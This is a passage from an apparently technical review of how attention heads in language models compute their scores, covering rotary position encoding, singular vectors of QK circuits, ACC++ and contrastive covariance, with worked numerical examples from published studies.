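| Name of an aunt or uncle, on both sides | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
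| "Mary" and name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Bias and name | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Error terms | -0.2 | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The aunt-or-uncle match supplies 1.5 of the score of 4, but it explains none of the preference for "Sue" over "Sally", since both are names of aunts. Nearly all of that preference comes from the "Mary" match. (The small cross term differs only because we suppose that this head's scores also depend on distance, as they do in most current models. Otherwise the same two features, equally active, would contribute 0.1 in both columns.)

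Comparing "Sue" with "visiting" gives a different result. "Visiting" scores 1, from other features, and it isn't a name, so the aunt-or-uncle match adds its full 1.5 to the difference of 3. Whether a feature pair explains the attention to "Sue" therefore depends on which token "Sue" is compared with.

Interventions have the same ambiguity. If we remove the aunt-or-uncle feature at the query, the scores for both names fall by 1.5. The weight on "Sue" falls from 0.844 to about 0.74 because "visiting" gains weight, but "Sue" still gets 7.4 times as much attention as "Sally". If we instead remove the feature only at "Sue", that ratio falls to about 1.5.

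The weight on a token also depends on how many other tokens there are. If we add 1,000 unrelated tokens with a score of 0, the weight on "Sue" drops to about 5%, although its score is still ahead of the score for "Sally" by the same amount. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at the query would now cut the weight on "Sue" to about 1.2%. In a long text, a match that separates names of aunts from everything else can have a large effect on the weights, even if it doesn't favor one aunt over another.

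### Inhibition and fallback rules

The same-set suppression head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends to a foreign city because negative terms lower the scores of the country's own cities. If four of the country's cities score -3 each and a foreign city scores 0, the foreign city receives 83% of the attention among the five, but its list of feature pairs doesn't explain why. We can see the cause only by subtracting the list for one of the other cities from the foreign city's list, which turns the -3 into a difference of +3.

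A head can follow a fallback rule, "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B", just by scoring A higher than B, with no negative term. Suppose A scores 10, B scores 6 and 100 other tokens each score 0. When A is present, it gets 98% of the attention and B gets 2%. When A is absent, B gets 80%, even though its score and all the terms that add up to it are the same in both texts.

Luger and colleagues want to know how often heads use such rules. One probable example is the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which falls back to the beginning-of-text token.

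Current methods don't fully automate these explanations. Kamath and colleagues still have to search for the important inhibitory terms by hand. Subtracting two lists is easy, but someone must first choose which two keys to compare. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the preferred token can be compared with up to 999 others, and the important one may be a token the head would have attended to without a negative term. For a fallback rule, comparing tokens within a text that lacks A can't show that the head would have preferred A. That requires comparing texts with and without A, as Friedman and colleagues did when they inserted distracting words.

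### Rotary position encoding

The apostrophe head needs a signal that the apostrophe is the *previous* token, and its QK circuit cannot get that signal from the apostrophe's identity. In Gemma, as in most current language models, rotary position encoding (RoPE) provides it.

The head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before taking the dot product, it rotates each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each plane $c$ has its own rotation speed, $\theta_c$, in radians per token. Since rotating both arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, the tokens' positions affect the result only through the distance between them, $\Delta = q-k$.

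Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, use the angle between the two arrows in each plane to write the score as a sum over planes. With the usual scaling, it is

$$s(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\sum_{c=1}^{d_{\text{head}}/2} \lVert u_c\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert\,\cos(\theta_c\,\Delta + \phi_c)$$

where $u_c$ and $v_c$ are the query and key arrows, and $\phi_c$ is the angle between them before rotation. The content of the two tokens determines the lengths and also $\phi_c$, which shifts the distance at which the match is strongest. Content and position are therefore entangled in the score.

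In the standard version, the fastest plane turns by 1 radian per token, a full circle about every six tokens. The slowest turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The table shows what a feature pair would contribute if its arrows started out aligned and lay in a single plane, and the pair contributed 2 at distance zero.

| Speed (radians per token) | 1 token | 10 tokens | 30 tokens | 60 tokens |
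|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | -1.68 | 0.31 | -1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.08 | -1.98 | 1.92 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

At the middle speed, the same two features attract attention at a distance of 10 tokens and repel it at 30. By 60 tokens the arrows have almost completed a circle, and the pair attracts again. A real feature pair usually spreads over many planes, so its contribution is a sum of such curves.

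Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go!*, show that RoPE need not make attention fade with distance, although researchers often describe it that way. The scores do tend to decay if every query and key is the same constant vector, but for independent random vectors the expected score is zero at every distance. For any query and any distance, one can also construct a key whose score peaks at exactly that distance, by rotating each of the query's arrows so that RoPE brings it back into line with the original there. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly notes that the favoured position depends on the lengths and angles determined by the content, and not just on distance.

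### How heads use fast and slow rotations

Barbero and colleagues found that the query and key arrows in Gemma 7B were, on average, longest in the slow planes, where distance hardly changes the score. The fast planes were most active in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using them. Both were positional, one attending from each token to itself and the other to the token before.

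A head can attend to the previous token if all its keys are identical and each query is that same vector turned back by one step, because the rotation then lines up the query and key exactly at a distance of one. A fast plane is best for this because the next token along is already a full radian out of line. Gemma's heads closely resemble this construction. Without position encoding, a head could not learn the pattern, because it could not tell the copies apart in a text that repeats one token. The apostrophe head uses fast planes to detect an apostrophe in the previous position, and Barbero and colleagues believe that it uses a slow one to fall back to the beginning-of-text token.

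Arrow lengths only set an upper limit on what a plane can contribute to the score. They don't show whether the plane affects which tokens the head attends to. A slow plane with long arrows might add nearly the same amount to every key's score, and that shared amount would cancel in the softmax.

Removing dimensions is a more direct test. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) gave three models each question with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. They selected heads that attended strongly from the question and answer to the documents, and masked some of each head's 128 dimensions. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent.

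| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

These heads barely need their fast dimensions for the task. A fast plane can end up at almost any angle over a long and variable distance, so it cannot reliably support a match. When Chiang and Yogatama masked the 16 slowest dimensions, Llama and OLMo did badly if the answer was in the first document, but about as well as before if it was in the last, next to the question. This fits the idea that slow planes support matches over long distances. Qwen did equally badly wherever the answer was, so the masking may have damaged that model more generally, perhaps by disturbing its attention sinks.

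Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, measured how a head's attention changes when the content moves. They gave models a list of 256 names with favourite colours and swapped parts of the list. A head behaves positionally if its attention stays at the same positions, and symbolically if its attention moves with the words. A head can do both only if it attends uniformly, because swapping two tokens must then leave the score at each position unchanged and also exchange the two scores, so the scores must be equal. They also prove an approximate version, in which the variance of the scores is at most the sum of the head's average squared deviations from purely positional and purely symbolic behaviour.

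In Gemma-2-2B, early heads were mostly positional and later ones more symbolic. In an analysis of each plane as a small head, slow planes behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, with similar results in the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families. The fastest planes often produced uniform attention, which seems to conflict with the previous-token heads in Gemma 7B. The difference may come from the measure, which averages attention over blocks of the list. The effect of a plane that turns by a radian per token largely averages out within a block of several tokens.

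Other work also suggests that each head depends on only some of its planes. *FASA* (2026) reports that a small subset can reproduce a head's selection of tokens based on context, while the rest mainly add a preference for recent tokens and attention to sinks. *AdaRoPE* (2026) trained a one-head model on synthetic data and found that the useful rotation speeds depended on how far back the head had to look.

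Even a plane that turns by only 1/10,000 of a radian per token completes about two full circles over 128,000 tokens. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating plane cannot keep a purely content-based match reliable at unlimited length. They therefore trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the planes did not rotate. Perplexity fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia and was practically unchanged on a second dataset. The gain is small, but they lacked the resources to test texts longer than 8,000 tokens, where the change should matter more.

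Positional matches seem more fragile than symbolic ones in long texts. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) compares a task that requires counting back a given number of tokens with one that requires following matching letters. Both the paper's own small models and existing language models could do the letter task on much longer inputs than the counting task.

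### Attribution with rotation

Once QK attribution includes the rotation, the contribution of a feature pair becomes

$$\frac{a_i^q\, a_j^k\; d_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{k-q} W_K\, d_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $R_{k-q}$ rotates each plane by $\theta_c(k-q)$. The factor $d_i^\top W_{QK} d_j$ is then no longer a fixed property of two features, so a table of feature pairs computed at one distance may have the wrong signs at another. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) makes the same substitution for its own components and finds pairs whose effect on attention changes with the offset.

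Rotation also changes the role of the terms that combine the query with the key-side bias. Without it, these terms are the same for every key, apart from normalisation, and cancel when two keys are compared. Rotation makes them vary with distance, so they can favour a position regardless of which token is there. If a previous-token head's keys were nearly identical, its attribution would consist mainly of these terms, and a reader who looked only at feature pairs might conclude that the attribution had failed.

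Rotation can also break ties between equally good matches. Suppose the text had mentioned an Aunt Mary Jane before Aunt Mary Sue. "Jane" and "Sue" would both follow "Mary" and both be names of aunts, so their content terms would cancel, leaving only the effect of distance. Urrutia and colleagues (2025) tested one-layer models on a task of this kind, finding the last of several matches. Models with one rotation speed could not solve it, but models with two planes could if one plane did not rotate and the other rotated slowly enough. Position may also explain how a name attends to the nearest title, which Kamath and colleagues left open, but nobody has traced this in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

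*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives a way to keep $W_{QK}$ fixed in models such as Gemma-2, by first applying a position-dependent transformation to the residual-stream vectors. The scores stay the same, but a feature then has a different direction at each position, so the dependence on distance has only moved from the matrix to the features.

Sometimes the rotation itself is the inhibitory term. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) studied how a protein model predicts methionine, the amino acid with which most proteins begin. Removing the rotation from the isolated circuit left the prediction at the first position intact, but made the circuit predict methionine at every other position too. The content match was present throughout the sequence, and the rotation suppressed it everywhere except at the start.

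Gopalakrishnan and colleagues propose an encoding, PoPE, that separates the influence of content from that of distance. Content sets only the lengths of the arrows, and the angle depends on distance plus a learned constant. On a task such as finding the character three places to the left of "z" in a string, a model with PoPE was right 95% of the time, compared with 11% for RoPE. The separation would make the effect of distance easier to read. However, PoPE keeps the lengths positive by passing every query and key entry through softplus, a curved function, so the score is no longer bilinear in the residual stream and feature-pair contributions would not add up to it exactly. Removing softplus from a 124-million-parameter model raised its perplexity from 21.33 to 21.57, slightly worse than ordinary RoPE's 21.55.

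## Finding the query and key directions a head compares

Researchers can look for the query and key directions that a head compares without starting from an SAE's features. One method is to take the singular value decomposition of the head's weights, which doesn't require running the model. Another is contrastive covariance, which uses the head's query and key vectors to compare pairs of tokens that share a chosen property with pairs that don't.

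### Singular vectors of the QK circuit

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each built from two directions and a strength. For a QK circuit it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{head}}} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where $u_i$ is a direction on the query side, $v_i$ is a direction on the key side, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is their strength, which is never negative. The directions are called singular vectors. They all have length 1, and those on the same side are perpendicular to one another. Putting this sum into the formula for the attention score gives

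$$s(q,k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_{i} \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top x_q)(v_i^\top x_k)$$

Each term multiplies how far the query position's vector extends along $u_i$ by how far the key position's vector extends along $v_i$. The terms add up exactly to the score, and a head in GPT-2 small has only 64 terms, compared with 10,000 for QK attribution with 100 active features at each position.

In the "Aunt Mary" example, the head gave "Sue" a score of 4. Suppose that only three singular pairs contributed to it:

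| Singular value | Query side, $u_i^\top x_q$ | Key side, $v_i^\top x_k$ | Product of all three | Contribution (divided by 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2 | -3 | -2 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 32 | 4.0 |

The pair with the largest singular value contributes least because these two tokens have only small components along its directions. In the third row, both tokens lie on the negative side of their directions, so the product is positive. A singular pair raises the score when the query and key fall on the same side and lowers it when they fall on opposite sides. One pair can therefore represent two unrelated matches, one on the positive side and one on the negative side.

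These directions may not mean anything, since every matrix has an SVD, even a matrix of random numbers. The method is useful only if training aligns the singular vectors with features.

### When singular vectors match features

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied this question in a small model whose features they could see. Each input turns on a random selection of features with random strengths, and a token's vector is the sum of their directions. The model has to recover the strengths from this vector, which is harder when features overlap. An attention head trains at the same time to reproduce the attention weights that follow from a target score:

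$$s_{\text{target}}(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{q} f_j^{k}$$

Here $f_i^q$ and $f_j^k$ are the strengths of two features at the query and key, and the researchers choose $T_{ij}$ to set how much attention that pair should attract.

With 20 features in 10 dimensions and no attention head, the features formed ten pairs of opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, $W_{QK}$ had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. This is expected because, if the two features have directions $w_0$ and $w_1$, the simplest matrix that gives the pair a high score is a multiple of $w_0 w_1^\top$, whose singular vectors are $w_0$ and $w_1$.

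Several pairs of features can also align with singular vectors at once, which is more surprising. Singular vectors on the same side are always perpendicular, so the features would have to be nearly perpendicular too. In the small model, the features moved to make this possible. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs that the head had to match, all 20 pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the target strengths. In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first. The next feature then shifted until it was perpendicular to the aligned one, which reduced the reconstruction error.

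Franco and colleagues also prove a theorem for features that stay fixed. Let the columns of $X$ be all the features that can occur in a query and the columns of $Y$ all those that can occur in a key, with $\Sigma_X = XX^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = YY^\top$. For a head that should attend when $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, training has a unique best solution:

$$W_{QK}^{\star} = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\big)^\top$$

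where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The inverse matrices correct for overlap between features, a step called whitening. Suppose that queries contain only two possible features, $x_1 = (1, 0)$ and $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A head that read along $x_1$ would also respond to $x_2$, because their dot product is 0.6. The formula instead gives $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which has a dot product of 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. The head can now tell the features apart, but its singular vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with the feature it detects. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ recovers the direction of $x_1$, but in a real model nobody knows $\Sigma_X$ exactly.

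The match is exact when $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity matrix, so that the features spread evenly in all directions. It is also exact when $x_1$ and $y_1$ are each perpendicular to all the other features on their side, as they became in the small model.

The proof covers slightly less than the informal statement. Its target attention weights come from a "teacher" head that already has the matrix $W_{QK}^\star$, so it shows that training on attention weights recovers that teacher. The teacher's matrix comes from requiring a score of 1 for the chosen pair of features and 0 for every other pair, which usually can't be satisfied exactly when features outnumber dimensions.

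Real features also do not spread evenly. Franco and colleagues proved a bound on the angle between a singular vector and its feature, which depends on how far $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are from an even spread. The bound is informative only if both deviations are below about 0.11 on their scale. Using SAE features as a stand-in for GPT-2's real ones, they measured deviations of 10 to 55, so the bound guarantees nothing about GPT-2. The evidence that singular vectors still align with unevenly spread features comes from another experiment with the small model, where the mean cosine similarity between the two stayed above 0.75 at deviations of up to 50. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers stretched the features along only one random direction and the features that mattered were perpendicular to begin with.

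A further ambiguity arises when a head matches two pairs equally strongly. If the features on each side are perpendicular and have length 1, then

$$x_1y_1^\top + x_2y_2^\top = \tfrac12 (x_1+x_2)(y_1+y_2)^\top + \tfrac12 (x_1-x_2)(y_1-y_2)^\top$$

and the SVD may return the mixtures on the right instead of the features on the left. The small model avoided this problem because all its target strengths differed.

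### A test in GPT-2 and Pythia

Because nobody knows a language model's true features, Franco and colleagues tested indirectly whether those features line up with singular vectors. If they do, and a head attends to a token because of one or two features, then one or two terms should account for most of the score. The researchers call this sparse attention decomposition.

Softmax responds to differences between scores, so they decompose a key's score relative to the average of the other keys. With $m$ keys, the relative score is

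$$\tilde{s}(q,k) = s(q,k) - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq k} s(q,j)$$

"Sue" scores 4 and the other two tokens score 2 and 1, so "Sue" scores 2.5 more than their average. Each singular pair contributes part of that difference.

The main test used Pythia-160M, a small model with saved copies from many points in training. Franco and colleagues gave it an indirect-object sentence about Simon and Andrew and examined 12 heads that earlier research had linked to the task. Early in training, the contributions were spread over many singular pairs. By the end, a few pairs supplied most of the relative score in many of the heads, but not all.

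A matrix with a few very large singular values could produce the same result without any alignment. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values unchanged, and the trend towards sparsity disappeared. The largest contributions also often came from pairs with some of the smallest singular values. The rotation test is the paper's best evidence that the directions in a real model matter, although it does not show what any of them represents. The researchers acknowledge that some singular vectors might follow directions that many features share.

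They also counted how many terms it takes to reach the full relative score. The heads in Pythia typically needed 1 to 4, and most of the GPT-2 heads they examined needed few across 128 sentences. These counts are less convincing because negative terms can make them small. If the terms are 5, 1, 1, -2 and -3, the total is 2, and the first term alone exceeds it, even though the absolute values of the other terms add up to 7.

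### Tracing attention back to earlier components

A singular vector can also help to identify which earlier component caused a head to attend somewhere. Franco and Crovella developed a method for this in 2025, called attention-causal communication (ACC). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces an improved version, ACC++. For one head and one pair of tokens, it works as follows:

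1. Split the residual-stream vector at the query position into the vectors that each earlier component wrote there.
2. Project each of these vectors onto each query-side singular vector. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients.
4. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

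ACC++ runs a similar search on the key side, where a signal can also affect the keys that compete for attention. It then repeats the process on the attention heads that wrote the selected signals. The result is a graph of the components behind one prediction, built from a single run of the model on the original text.

The number of candidates is large. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small can receive input from the embedding, 108 earlier heads and 9 MLPs. With 64 directions, this makes about 7,500 candidates on the query side alone. The older ACC chose components and directions separately, so it could include a component along directions where it had no effect. It also replaced the softmax with a linear approximation. On sentences with an indirect object, the changes made the average graph much smaller:

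| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

A smaller graph is better only if the missing parts were unnecessary. Removing the selected signals still brings each attention weight below the threshold, and the graphs overlap considerably with circuits found by patching. Most signals in the graphs use a single singular direction, as we would expect from alignment. One weakness is that the researchers set the threshold by a rule of thumb for each model and dataset. ACC++ also does not trace a signal further back if it came from an MLP.

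The researchers labeled each signal by having a language model read the texts where it was strongest and propose a short description. They then tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a vague description can pass and texts where the signal is weaker are ignored.

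ACC++ needs only one prompt, so it can show when a model solves the same task in different ways. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for indirect-object sentences fell into two clusters, depending on which name came first. Name mover head 9.9 received quite different signals in each cluster. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the labelling model described as the second item in a parallel pair. S-inhibition head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 attended to "Kelly".

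When the right name comes first, it can't be the second item of the pair, and head 9.9 received vaguer signals about sentence structure instead. This agrees with the earlier finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly carry information about position. Averaging over both kinds of sentence could therefore hide how the head chooses a name. Pythia's graphs depended more on wording than on the order of the names, so the two clusters are not a general property of the task.

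The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese sentences, but some signals differed by language. The graphs for two languages differed more when the languages were less closely related. The correlation between graph differences and a measure of the languages' family relationship was 0.88, based on only six pairs of languages.

### Describing heads from their singular vectors

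In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to describe every head in Llama 3.2-1B from its weights rather than starting from a prompt. They took the three strongest singular pairs of each of the 512 heads and treated each singular vector like an SAE feature. A language model described the texts that activated the vector most. They then measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate the vector, using an F1 score on which random guessing gets 0.143.

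Head 25 in layer 11 appears to be polysemantic:

| Singular pair | Query side | F1 | Key side | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Phrases such as "from" and a place | 0.85 | "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations of places | 0.67 |
| Second | Cultural and religious festivals | 0.96 | Months, holidays and seasonal events | 1.00 |

In one text, this head attended strongly from "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween". When Cho and colleagues set the second singular value to zero, that attention fell considerably, so the match between festivals and seasonal events contributed to it. The strongest pair seems to concern places instead. Franco and colleagues cite a similar result by Ahmad and colleagues (2025), who switched separate computations within one head on or off by intervening along individual singular directions.

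Cho and colleagues warn against treating a high F1 score as evidence that a direction is meaningful, because automatic methods can also produce plausible descriptions of random directions. The ablation is better evidence, but it covers only selected examples. Many singular vectors scored zero, though some of these may represent something the words in a text do not show, such as a grammatical role.

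Looking only at the three strongest pairs is also risky, because in Pythia the pairs that determined where a head attended were often among the weakest. The strongest pairs may respond partly to how much information a word carries, not only to a specific match. Cho and colleagues estimated this information for 800 words by measuring how much each word changes the model's answers to 150 questions. Words that carry more information, such as famous names, tended to lie further along the strongest key directions.

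In models with rotary position encoding, decomposing $W_{QK}$ without the rotation gives the exact score only when the query and key are at the same position. Franco and colleagues found that singular vectors of this unrotated matrix still matched features in a version of their small model that used rotary encoding. Features that had to match at any distance were in slowly rotating planes. But the model's texts were only 16 tokens long, so the result may not hold for long texts.

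Cho and colleagues also used the strongest singular pair to map all the heads into one space, where heads with similar directions lie close together. Closer heads tended to have more similar attention patterns, but the correlation was weak, so the map is not yet a reliable guide to what a head does.

### Contrastive covariance

Contrastive covariance starts from a property that someone already suspects the head of matching. Lee and colleagues collect many queries $q$, each with two keys. The key $k^+$ shares the property with the query, the key $k^-$ does not, and the two keys should agree in every other respect. Here $q$ and $k$ are the head's own query and key vectors, after multiplication by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The method averages the matrix $qk^\top$ over each kind of pair and subtracts:

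$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big]$$

An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions in query space and key space that correspond to the property. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions, or rank, as the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares.

An invented head with two dimensions shows why the subtraction works. The first number in each vector is 1 for a person and -1 for a place, and the second is 1 for a singular noun and -1 for a plural. All four combinations are equally common. To isolate the first property, let $k^+$ match the query in both numbers and let $k^-$ match only in the second:

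$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The match in grammatical number is the same in both averages, so it cancels. The result has rank 1, and its singular vectors lie along the first dimension for both the query and the key.

The sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ is the average difference between the dot products of matching and non-matching pairs, which is 2 here. A pair of singular vectors adds to this difference only to the extent that its query and key directions align. If they are perpendicular, the property affects both the query and the key but does not raise the score, however large the singular value is. A large singular value is therefore evidence that the head uses the match only if the two directions also align.

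Lee and colleagues first tried the method on single attention heads trained to find one item among 16. Two hidden variables identified the right item, and each variable had a known number of dimensions. Most heads solved the task with 99% accuracy. If a head had enough dimensions for both variables together, the method recovered the rank of each. In one example, the first variable took values at the corners of a cube. Plotting the queries and keys in the recovered directions showed the same eight corners, with matching queries and keys in the same places.

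They then checked whether the head used these directions. Let $P$ be the projection onto the property's directions in key space. For the keys $k_a$ and $k_b$ of two items, they exchanged only the parts in those directions:

$$\tilde{k}_a = k_a + P(k_b - k_a), \qquad \tilde{k}_b = k_b + P(k_a - k_b)$$

Swapping the parts of the key for both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the other one. Swapping the same number of random dimensions moved much less. The random swaps became more effective as the two variables took up more of the head's dimensions, because swapping nearly every dimension is almost the same as swapping the whole key.

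### Categories in filter heads

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. They started with filter heads, which Sharma and colleagues described in 2025. Given a list of items and a question about one category, such as fruit, these heads attend to the items in that category. Lee and colleagues wrote 2,000 such prompts and chose the three heads that most favoured the right items. For each category, the matching keys were those of the items in it, and the non-matching keys were those of the other items.

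In Llama, the matrix for each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) had rank 1. This may say less about the head than it seems to. If the queries in all the prompts that ask for fruit are nearly the same vector $\bar{q}$, then

$$\Delta C \approx \bar{q}\,\big(\bar{k}^+ - \bar{k}^-\big)^\top$$

where $\bar{k}^+$ and $\bar{k}^-$ are the average keys for fruits and for other items. A matrix of this form always has rank 1, even if the head represents the differences between fruits in several dimensions.

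In the space formed by the five directions, items from the same category clustered together, and the queries for the categories were arranged in the same way as the keys. With 13 categories, related ones such as countries, states and cities also lay close to each other.

In 1,000 new prompts, swapping these five dimensions between an item in the requested category and an item outside it moved attention towards the item outside the category. Swapping random sets of five dimensions had much less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads also depend on something other than the five category directions.

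### Matching objects to boxes

In the other task, the model had to track which objects were in which boxes. A prompt listed nine pairs, such as a hat in box O and jam in box Z, and ended with a question about which box held the jam. Connecting two items in this way is called binding, and earlier research had suggested that models use more than one method to do it. A head might use order, attending to the second box because the jam was in the second pair. It might also use the object's identity, attending to the box that carries information about jam. In an ordinary prompt, both methods lead to box Z.

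Lee and colleagues separated order from identity by changing one while holding the other fixed. For order, every prompt asked about the same object, but its place in the list varied. The matching key was the box in the same place as the object, and the non-matching keys were the other boxes. For identity, they copied each prompt and put a different object in the same place, such as a pen instead of the jam. The matching key was the box in the original prompt, and the non-matching key was the same box in the copy.

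They applied this to nine heads in Llama that attended to the right box at least 30% of the time. Order usually had rank 2 or 3, so these heads do not give each of the nine places a separate dimension. Identity usually had rank 9 or 10 with nine objects, but the rank levelled off as the researchers used more, so the heads do not give each object a separate dimension either.

When Lee and colleagues swapped the order directions of two boxes, some attention moved from the correct box to the other one. Swapping the identity directions also moved some of it, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. The order test is particularly convincing because its objects did not appear in the prompts used to find the directions. Lee and colleagues also ran the category and box swaps in Qwen, but they give ranks only for Llama.

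The directions can also divide each attention score into explained and unexplained parts. Let $P_{\text{order}}$ and $P_{\text{identity}}$ be the projections onto the two sets of directions in query space. The query splits into

$$q_{\text{order}} = P_{\text{order}}\,q, \qquad q_{\text{identity}} = P_{\text{identity}}(q - q_{\text{order}}), \qquad q_{\text{rest}} = q - q_{\text{order}} - q_{\text{identity}}$$

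and the dot product of each part with a key, divided by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, gives that part's share of the score. The three shares add up to the whole. In one example, a head relied more on identity than on order, though this may only reflect the larger number of identity dimensions. The split also revealed errors that the attention weights would have hidden, such as a wrong box that received a high score from the order directions.

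If the two sets of directions overlap, the shares depend on which set is removed first. Suppose order occupies the direction (1, 0) and identity the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the query and key are both (2, 1). Their dot product is 5. Removing order first assigns 4.0 to order, 1.6 to identity and -0.6 to the rest. Removing identity first assigns 4.0 to identity and 1.6 to order. Lee and colleagues removed order first because it has fewer dimensions. A claim that one kind of information matters more is safe only if it holds whichever set is removed first.

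### Choosing between weights and contrasts

The SVD requires no prior idea of what a head does, so it could reveal a match that nobody expected, like the years in the line-width head. However, someone then has to work out what each direction means. The SVD also treats every singular vector separately, so if a head represents order in three dimensions, the SVD will not show that three of the vectors belong together.

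Contrastive covariance finds a property that spans several dimensions as a single unit, and researchers know from the start which property it is. But it can find only properties they thought to vary, and any other difference between their matching and non-matching keys will also end up in the result. For example, if the fruits in a list tended to have shorter names than the other items, the direction for fruit could partly represent word length. Lee and colleagues see finding components without human guidance as the natural next step.

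Neither method can fully separate features when a head has too few dimensions for them. In Franco and colleagues' small model, a head with 5 dimensions had to match up to 10 pairs of features. The strongest feature pairs kept their own singular vectors, while the weakest shared the singular vectors with the smallest singular value. The head could then respond to a query feature from one of these weak pairs and a key feature from another. In Lee and colleagues' small heads, their method no longer recovered the ranks of variables that shared dimensions. The results may differ because some matches clearly mattered more than others in the first model, whereas the second needed both variables to find the right item. It is not known how crowded the heads of large models are. Order and identity together take up at most about 13 dimensions in the Llama heads, but those heads may match many other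 features.

The evidence that the directions have causal effects is strongest for contrastive covariance, because the swaps used many new prompts and compared the results with random directions of the same rank. The evidence for singular vectors varies. Sparse attention decomposition is only an observation about how a score divides up. Cho and colleagues intervened by setting a singular value to zero, but they did not need to predict the effect. ACC++ selects signals because removing them lowers an attention weight, so the drop in that weight is not an independent test.

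A change in attention need not change the model's answer. Lee and colleagues measured how far attention moved between boxes, but not whether the model then named a different box. ACC++ provides some evidence about the effect on answers. Removing some of its signals often affected how well the model chose the right name, even though the residual stream barely changed (cosine similarity of about 0.99 between before and after).

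## Splitting and regrouping heads into simpler units

The methods so far explain the attention scores of individual heads. This works less well when one head does several unrelated jobs, as the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku does, or when a model divides one job among several heads. Researchers have therefore tried rebuilding attention layers from simpler units, cutting their weights into smaller pieces, and retraining models to use less attention.

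### Several jobs in one head

Single neurons in an MLP often respond to unrelated things too, but Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron, unlike a head, can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it is active for both car brands and legal terms, it writes in the same direction in both cases, and later layers can tell the two apart only by also reading other neurons. A polysemantic neuron therefore always involves superposition.

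A head can write in up to $d_{\text{head}}$ independent directions. Suppose that its OV circuit is

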